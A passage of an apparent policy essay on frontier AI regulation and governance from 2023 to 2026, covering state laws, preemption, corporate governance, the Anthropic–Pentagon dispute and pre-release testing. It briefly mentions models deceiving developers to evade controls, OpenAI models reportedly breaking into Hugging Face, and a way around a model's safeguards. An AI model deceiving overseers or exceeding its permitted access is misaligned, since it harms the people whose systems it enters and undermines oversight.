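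Lawmakers can require disclosure without knowing the right precautions. Developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators later use this evidence to write stricter rules for the risks that prove real. Amodei also had a political reason for favoring disclosure, since most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. He wrote that measures like disclosure "felt like all that was possible".

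Competition was another reason. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. There was some evidence for this. In July xAI had launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislators also wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

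Disclosure was also cheap for the leading companies, because the law mostly required them to continue what they were doing.

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He said Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. He wanted testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block releases.

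The disclosure laws contributed little to this change of mind, because the evidence he cited came from Anthropic's own model. SB 53 had been in force only five months, and California did not have to publish its first summary of reported incidents until January 2027. Anthropic chose to tell the public about Mythos. Another developer might have kept such a discovery secret, which is a good reason to keep disclosure mandatory even after stricter rules arrive.

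### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), his office said the law filled a gap left by the federal government's failure to pass comprehensive AI policy.

The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 1047 had used the cost of training instead of revenue. A rich company could avoid SB 53 by training a dangerous model with less computing power.

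The risks in question are catastrophic, meaning that a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

According to the text passed by the California Legislature, a large developer must:

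- publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights, and then follow that framework
- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally
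- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the fines apply only to large developers. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers.

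SB 53 omits most of what made SB 1047 controversial. It sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release, and it does not require developers to undergo audits or be able to shut their models down. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that could face it. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it.

SB 53's most powerful provision is probably the duty to follow the published framework, because it turns a voluntary policy into one the state can enforce. But a company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2026, SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

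The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen weights or loss of control. The only kind that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in.

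### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, in a tougher form than the governor later signed. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the legislature's version would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and review them every year. It would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought most of the bill into line with California's law, and Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* reported that the maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million.

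The final version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds and much of its wording, but differs mainly in enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final version 27 March 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
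| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can officials add reporting duties? | No, they can only recommend changes to the law | Yes, by regulation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

Large developers must also register with the New York office, name their main owners and pay its running costs. The office's power to write regulations may matter more than the fines, because it can ask for more information without waiting for the legislature. Anthropic had wanted California's regulators to have this kind of flexibility. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the law as another unique state standard, in tension with the Trump administration's wish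 for a single federal one.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 of July 2026 goes significantly further than the other two laws because it requires independent audits of large developers every year. According to Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect in January 2027, the audits start a year later, and the maximum fines are the same as in New York.

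### What the companies said before and after

Anthropic was the clearest supporter of SB 53. It preferred federal rules but wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests than the bill required. It was slower to support New York's RAISE bill. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position and worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller firms. A year later Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass.

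OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. A month before the bill passed, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter that did not mention it by name. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, both of which OpenAI had just done. Lehane argued that federal testers had access to sensitive information and national security expertise that no state could match, and that duplicate requirements would help Chinese competitors.

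He was right about expertise, but a developer's agreement with CAISI was voluntary and did not require the developer to tell the public anything. California adopted a much narrower version of the idea. A developer can meet the state's duty to report incidents by following a federal rule, but only if the state finds that rule at least as strict as its own.

After Newsom signed the law, OpenAI welcomed this provision as a move towards harmonising state and federal rules. Meta, which had also lobbied against the bill, called the law a positive step. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Google, Microsoft and xAI were less involved in the public debate over the two bills, though Google had already asked the federal government to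 override state laws.

### The attempts to stop the states

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt state laws. In March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for a national AI plan, OpenAI requested protection from state AI bills. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI frequently invoked China in its proposals and said China would benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". TechTarget reported that Google also wanted the plan to include preemption.

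In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI's Lehane proposed that companies voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, review their models in return for federal protection from liability and state rules. The exchange would be uneven, because a company could stop cooperating at any time, whereas the states would need Congress to restore their powers.

When Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, its chair, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to adopt a heavy-handed, European-style system requiring government approval before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of state rules, and wanted a single light-touch federal framework. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models and require them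 to pass tests before release. Cruz's question was leading, and the EU's AI Act does not require official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. But Altman could have defended a narrow licence for the most dangerous systems and did not do so.

Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to support the ban.

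Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and nobody could predict what states would need to do in ten. He argued that a ban without a federal plan would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal disclosure standard instead, and was willing to let it replace state laws once it existed.

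On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. An order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration planned to sue states and reduce their federal broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after the order (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

### One national rule or many

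Supporters of preemption often cite the number of state bills. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 in March 2025. But most bills never become law, and many of these concerned matters such as deepfakes or biased software, not catastrophic risks.

The frontier laws themselves give a better idea of the burden on developers. A developer that discovers an incident has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. It can satisfy both laws by meeting the shorter deadline, but it has to deal with two offices, and with auditors as well once Illinois's requirement begins. The laws would conflict if one state required something that another prohibited, such as publishing the details of a test. That has not happened under these three laws, but it becomes more likely as more states pass their own.

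Expertise and representation are better arguments for a national rule. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI objected to states "in effect making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". State officials lack the classified information needed to judge some weapons risks. Because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, a strict rule in California can also determine what people in Texas may use, although Texans cannot vote there. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimated that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, so few developers could ignore those states.

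States can act faster than Congress, which is an argument for letting them regulate. California passed a new law within a year of its governor vetoing an earlier bill. Altman asked Congress for a law on frontier AI in May 2023, and OpenAI was still urging it to pass one in September 2026.

States can also experiment. Illinois's legislators added yearly audits to California's approach, and OpenAI included the same requirement in its June 2026 proposal for a federal law. If the ten-year ban had passed, Congress would have had no state frontier laws in force to learn from. This is strong evidence for letting states go first, though it does not show that their laws should stay in force once Congress acts.

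### A ceiling or a floor

OpenAI wants states to develop similar laws and Congress then to adopt them nationally, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's June plan for testing and regulating frontier models, builds on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Once a comprehensive federal law is in place, Congress would preempt state laws "that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks", but states could still make rules on subjects such as child safety and electricity. This was a considerable change from March 2025, when OpenAI offered only voluntary cooperation in return for preemption.

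Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, considered the blueprint a serious starting point but saw dangers in giving up state laws in exchange for federal rules. Congress might weaken state laws that were already compromises, and the federal government might enforce the result selectively or not at all. If Congress preempted all state laws on frontier risk and never acted again, the country would have given up a great deal for modest disclosure rules. He would accept preemption of specific duties that the federal law also covers, such as audits and safety frameworks.

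OpenAI's view of state action soon changed again. In July Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond the common elements of the three laws. In August, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By September Lehane (2026) was writing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place". He endorsed four more California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them.

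He also wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which was true by then, but he left out the company's opposition in 2025. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, gave a less flattering explanation for the August request in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the extra monitoring could create a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones, though he thought it might also be necessary. This objection is weaker while most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

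Amodei also changed his position between 2025, when he was willing to let a federal disclosure standard replace state laws, and November 2026, when he opposed broad preemption in the second part of his essay on pacing. He now wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. Nathan Calvin's complaint about preemption in Anthropic's draft bill suggests that the company may accept less in negotiations than Amodei asks for in public.

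If Congress had passed OpenAI's June proposal immediately, California would probably have lost the power to make the amendment that OpenAI requested in August. California could still have made that amendment under a federal floor.

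## 2023 to 2026: who should decide, and how the public is to be heard

Congress and the states disagree about which of them should regulate frontier AI. Voters can remove lawmakers at either level but have no such power over the AI companies, which still mostly decide for themselves what to train, what a model may say and which customers it may serve. Nearly all the companies' leaders say they want AI to be democratic, but they mean different things by it.

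### Four meanings of "democratic"

*Democratising AI* (2023), by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, separates four meanings of the term: wide access to AI, a share in building it, a share in its profits, and a say in decisions about it. A country could have one without the others. For example, everyone might use the same free assistant while one company trains it, keeps the profits and decides what it will refuse to discuss. Giving the public a say can also conflict with wide access, because voters might want to keep a dangerous model off the market.

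| Meaning | Who stresses it | What they have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Altman, Zuckerberg | Capable AI for everyone, mostly through their companies' own services |
| Building | LeCun, Mistral, Huang | Open weights that other people can adapt |
| Profits | Altman, Amodei | A charitable foundation's stake in OpenAI; taxes that pay for income support |
| A say | Bengio, Russell, Amodei, and Altman in some statements | Regulators, laws and other public decisions |

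Altman has used all four. In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, he wrote that access is not enough, and that key decisions about AI need to be made through democratic processes and "not just made by AI labs". He did not name any decision that OpenAI would hand over, or any body that would receive it.

Two months later, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out the company's plans in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They want many people, companies and countries to build AI and hold power, and they support public oversight and an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. But the three main goals they list for OpenAI are to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while sharing the gains, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". These goals cover access and profits, but none of them gives anyone outside OpenAI a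 say.

Plans for sharing profits also differ in who decides how the money is spent. Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could tax AI companies or capital gains to pay for a basic income. Elected legislatures would then decide who gets the money. OpenAI relies partly on its foundation, whose board decides how to spend the foundation's share.

Amodei argues more broadly in his June 2026 essay that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A fully automated army of drones might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. A government could also use AI to work out the details of every citizen's life from widely available information. Amodei's example for companies is the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state.

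He therefore wants checks on both. A court or legal panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. Access to AI would then protect people from the state, a more specific purpose than Altman gives it. Companies would face regulation and would also divide power internally more than private firms usually do.

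Amodei also describes public concern about AI as democratic accountability "working as it should". That is only partly right, because concern leads to accountability only when it changes what a company or government does.

Altman, by contrast, said in an August 2026 interview that people who fear losing control of AI might give up a lot of liberty for safety, and so help a small group take control. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. The two agree that a few people should not control AI, but Altman puts more trust in wide access and Amodei in formal checks.

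### Asking the public how a model should behave

Both companies have tried asking the public directly. In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI within the limits of the law. It suggested questions such as when a model should criticise public figures. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it for the time being.

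One of the winning teams, the Meaning Alignment Institute, used a chatbot to interview roughly 500 Americans on the values behind their views of how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% felt the process had represented them well. Another team used a language model to write five statements intended to represent together a wide range of opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to each user. Of 100 people who saw the statements, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented.

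These results are encouraging, but the questions were fairly narrow. When OpenAI reviewed the grants in January 2024, it also reported that people often changed their minds, that teams had trouble reaching people with limited access to digital technology, and that a single agreed answer could hide disagreement. It set up a small team to continue the work.

In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI changed some passages where they disagreed, but the company itself decided which disagreements to act on.

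Anthropic's trial went further in one respect, because it trained a model on the result. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. During training, a model uses these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and later to pick the better of two answers. Anthropic's staff wrote the original list. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write another.

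The researchers recruited 1,094 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 35 each. The software identified two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers kept statements that had support in both groups, combined similar ones, and reworded them as instructions a model could use in training.

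About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, compared a model trained on the public's version with one trained on the company's:

- The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age, disability and gender.
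- The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless.
- They reflected similar political views.
- On contentious subjects, the public's model was more likely to recast the question in positive terms than to refuse.

The trial had little effect on products. In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the trial, about disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. The public's full list did not replace the company's. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff had written with comments from outside experts.

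The trial removes one possible excuse for ignoring the public, since the model did no worse on the main tests when it followed the public's principles. But the researchers asked participants only how a chatbot should answer. Participants had no vote on whether Anthropic should train a more powerful model, when to release it or whether to sell it to an army. They were also all Americans, although Claude had users in other countries, and the researchers decided how to merge and word the statements. The exercise was closer to a careful survey than to an election, because participants could not make the company comply.

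### OpenAI's nonprofit

The companies have also offered a substitute for public control: directors or trustees who have a duty to a mission and not only to investors. OpenAI's arrangement dates from its founding as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. It capped what investors could earn, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

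OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in him. It could do this because its directors had no duty to increase profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, Altman was back as chief executive five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not run the company without investors' money and the staff.

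OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

Legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI employees objected in an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, *Not for Private Gain* (2025). They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, not to build it. They argued that no amount of money would serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. They also thought the public would lose its only legal protection. An attorney general can sue to enforce a charity's duties, but in a public benefit corporation only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit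 and purpose, and they have reason to want more profit.

The letter listed six safeguards at risk. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that several of them kept OpenAI focused on its mission. OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control and completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, which kept some of the six safeguards. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions the state's attorney general obtained.

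| Safeguard in the open letter | Position after the restructuring |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission; on other matters they may also consider investors |
| Attorneys general can enforce the duty to the public | They still can, through the nonprofit |
| A cap on investors' profits | No cap |
| A mostly independent board | OpenAI describes seven of the nonprofit's eight directors as independent |
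| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has access to the company's technology but no exclusive claim to AGI |
| The 2018 Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a careful rival | The company agreed to follow the Charter, but the April 2026 principles omit the promise |

Microsoft received 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and access to its technology through 2032, including any AGI that an independent panel has verified, according to Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

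The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Its safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These are strong powers on paper, but the two boards have mostly the same members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, initially also sat on the company's board, and one more was to step down from it within a year. The Foundation's directors would therefore mostly be correcting decisions they had made themselves.

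The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate, because a long delay to an important model could reduce the value of its stake. Giving charity a larger share of the profits can therefore make the people who control safety more reluctant to use their powers.

Voters' one remaining link to OpenAI is the attorney general of Delaware, who represents a charity's beneficiaries under state law. Because the nonprofit's beneficiary is all of humanity, an official elected by one of the smallest US states represents everyone in dealings with OpenAI. The attorney general can go to court if the nonprofit abandons its mission, but does not approve models or take part in ordinary decisions.

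### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it did not think this was enough, because the law lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public. In 2023 it described an additional body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It reasoned that customers and suppliers can negotiate with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the company's directors. They have appointed, among others, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

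By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the Trust could appoint four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to rely on its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would.

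The rules for overriding the Trust have changed. In 2023 a large enough majority of stockholders could alter it without the trustees' consent, which Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described as "a kind of failsafe" for investors. At the listing, dissolving the Trust required the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so outside investors can no longer do it against the founders' wishes. But the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If those votes count towards the required majority, the founders could dissolve the Trust alone.

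Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees' directors wanted to hold back a very advanced model for more tests, the founders and employees could join forces to take away the trustees' control. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that lowers the share price would cost them a great deal. Stavros Gadinis, at Berkeley's law school, noted that the Trust and the founders had agreed about delaying Mythos, but that Anthropic believed it was ahead of its rivals at the time. The Trust has not yet been tested by a public disagreement with the founders.

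The trust's independence is also incomplete. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, as Anthropic explained when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee. Anthropic later hired Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer. That isn't necessarily improper, but trustees may find it harder to oppose a company that might later hire them.

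The Trust is better protected from investors than OpenAI's Foundation in one way, because its shares carry no right to profits. The Foundation has the stronger connection to the public, because elected officials can enforce its duties. Neither structure gives the public a vote, and in both, the people who can stop a model depend heavily on executives for information about it.

### The call to wait for public support

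In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, as did people who rarely agree about politics, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

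The condition about public support is unusual. A regulator might approve a system because it passed its tests, but under this statement even a safe system would have to wait until the public wanted it. The institute also published a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured developing it as fast as possible. An organisation that wanted a ban commissioned the poll, and people may answer differently after hearing what they might gain from superhuman AI, but the difference is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

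Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The signatories had not said how to measure consensus or support, whose public counted, or who would lift the ban. These are serious gaps, especially the question of whose public counts, since Americans might agree to a system that would affect people everywhere. Russell replied to a different criticism, that the statement was a blanket ban. He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction.

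The statement is a useful test of Altman's April 2026 principle about democratic decisions. Whether to build superintelligence is surely a key decision about AI, and OpenAI has already made much of that decision by aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A democratic process would not have to be a referendum, and a legislature might well decide to go ahead. But if OpenAI sets the goal and the public only helps to choose the safeguards, the public has no say in whether OpenAI builds the technology.

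### A company's refusal and a government's authority

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested the other half of Amodei's argument, that companies should be able to check governments. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and its models already ran on classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use only AI models without company rules that might limit lawful military uses, according to Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026).

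Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the department using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree to any lawful use of Claude.

Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He gave different reasons for the two limits. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and thought some forms of it were legal only because the law had not kept up. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence, but said current models were too unreliable to control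 them.

Besides ending the contract, President Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Altman said this agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

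The argument for letting the government decide starts from the fact that voters can replace a president but not Amodei. In a post quoted by Common Dreams, Trump wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", not an AI company. America First Policy Institute's *Big Tech wants the final say in national security. That's a problem* argues that only people accountable to the public should decide how the military uses technology. If a few companies supply a technology the military cannot do without, a refusal by one of them starts to resemble a veto, and a company with worse values could use the same power for worse ends.

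Amodei conceded in writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose other suppliers. But he maintained that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not particular operations, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a ban on fully autonomous targeting would limit what a commander could do in a battle. Still, a manufacturer that knows its product is unreliable for some purpose has good reason not to sell it for that purpose.

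In a democracy, people can generally decline to work for the government on terms they object to, and say so publicly, so the case for a right to refuse doesn't depend on whether Amodei was right about either limit. Anthropic warned that punishing it would set a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government. In a letter to the department, Senator Markey's office argued that the department should negotiate enforceable safeguards with its AI suppliers and not use national security powers to avoid them. It is also unwise to defer completely to the government of the day on surveillance of citizens, since its critics may be among the people it watches.

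Courts have reached different answers under different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August 2026. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" and found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that only its actions mattered under the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,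 writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not ban it from the rest of the government. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the administration opposed the request on 18 November.

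The government has the better claim to decide what its forces may do, as Anthropic does to decide what it will sell. The department can respect both claims by buying from another supplier. The designation is troubling because it also pressed other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, so the next supplier stands to lose business if it refuses.

A company's refusal protects the public only while its rivals also refuse. Tech Policy Press described the choice as whether the state should set limits through law and oversight or the developer should build them into its product. A law would bind the department whichever supplier it used, and voters could hold the legislators who wrote it to account. In his June essay, Amodei asks for laws that would stop the government from buying Americans' data for bulk analysis and ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. He would still allow these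 weapons against foreign enemies, under rules that keep their use accountable to courts and senior officers. The law he wants is therefore looser than the contract terms Anthropic was defending.

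## June to September 2026: three plans for testing models before release

While Anthropic and the Defense Department argued over what the government could do with Claude, the administration began to influence when the public could use new models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hassabis each published a plan for how outsiders should test a frontier model before release. The plans differ most on who, if anyone, should be able to stop a release.

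### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected partners, including the government. The White House then asked the company not to add more partners, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. No law gave officials the power to enforce that request. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

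In May the administration drafted an executive order to make the procedure formal. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. President Trump postponed signing the order. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, the blogger Alberto says he thinks the White House made the review voluntary because the president did not want to look like a regulator.

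Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval.

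Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which says it had about 90 minutes' warning, could not check its users' citizenship, so it shut out everyone, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Officials cited a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", FGS Global (2026) reported.

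On 26 June, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes these events and adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

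When Trump signed the order, Ball predicted that it would amount to compulsory licensing, and by late June he thought he had been right. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he complained above all that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He also pointed out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of waiting is expensive.

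His description fits the order and the Commerce directive together better than it fits the order alone. The order gave officials no power to stop a release. But after they used export controls to take one company's models offline, its competitors could hardly treat the next request as optional.

### Anthropic's agency for AI

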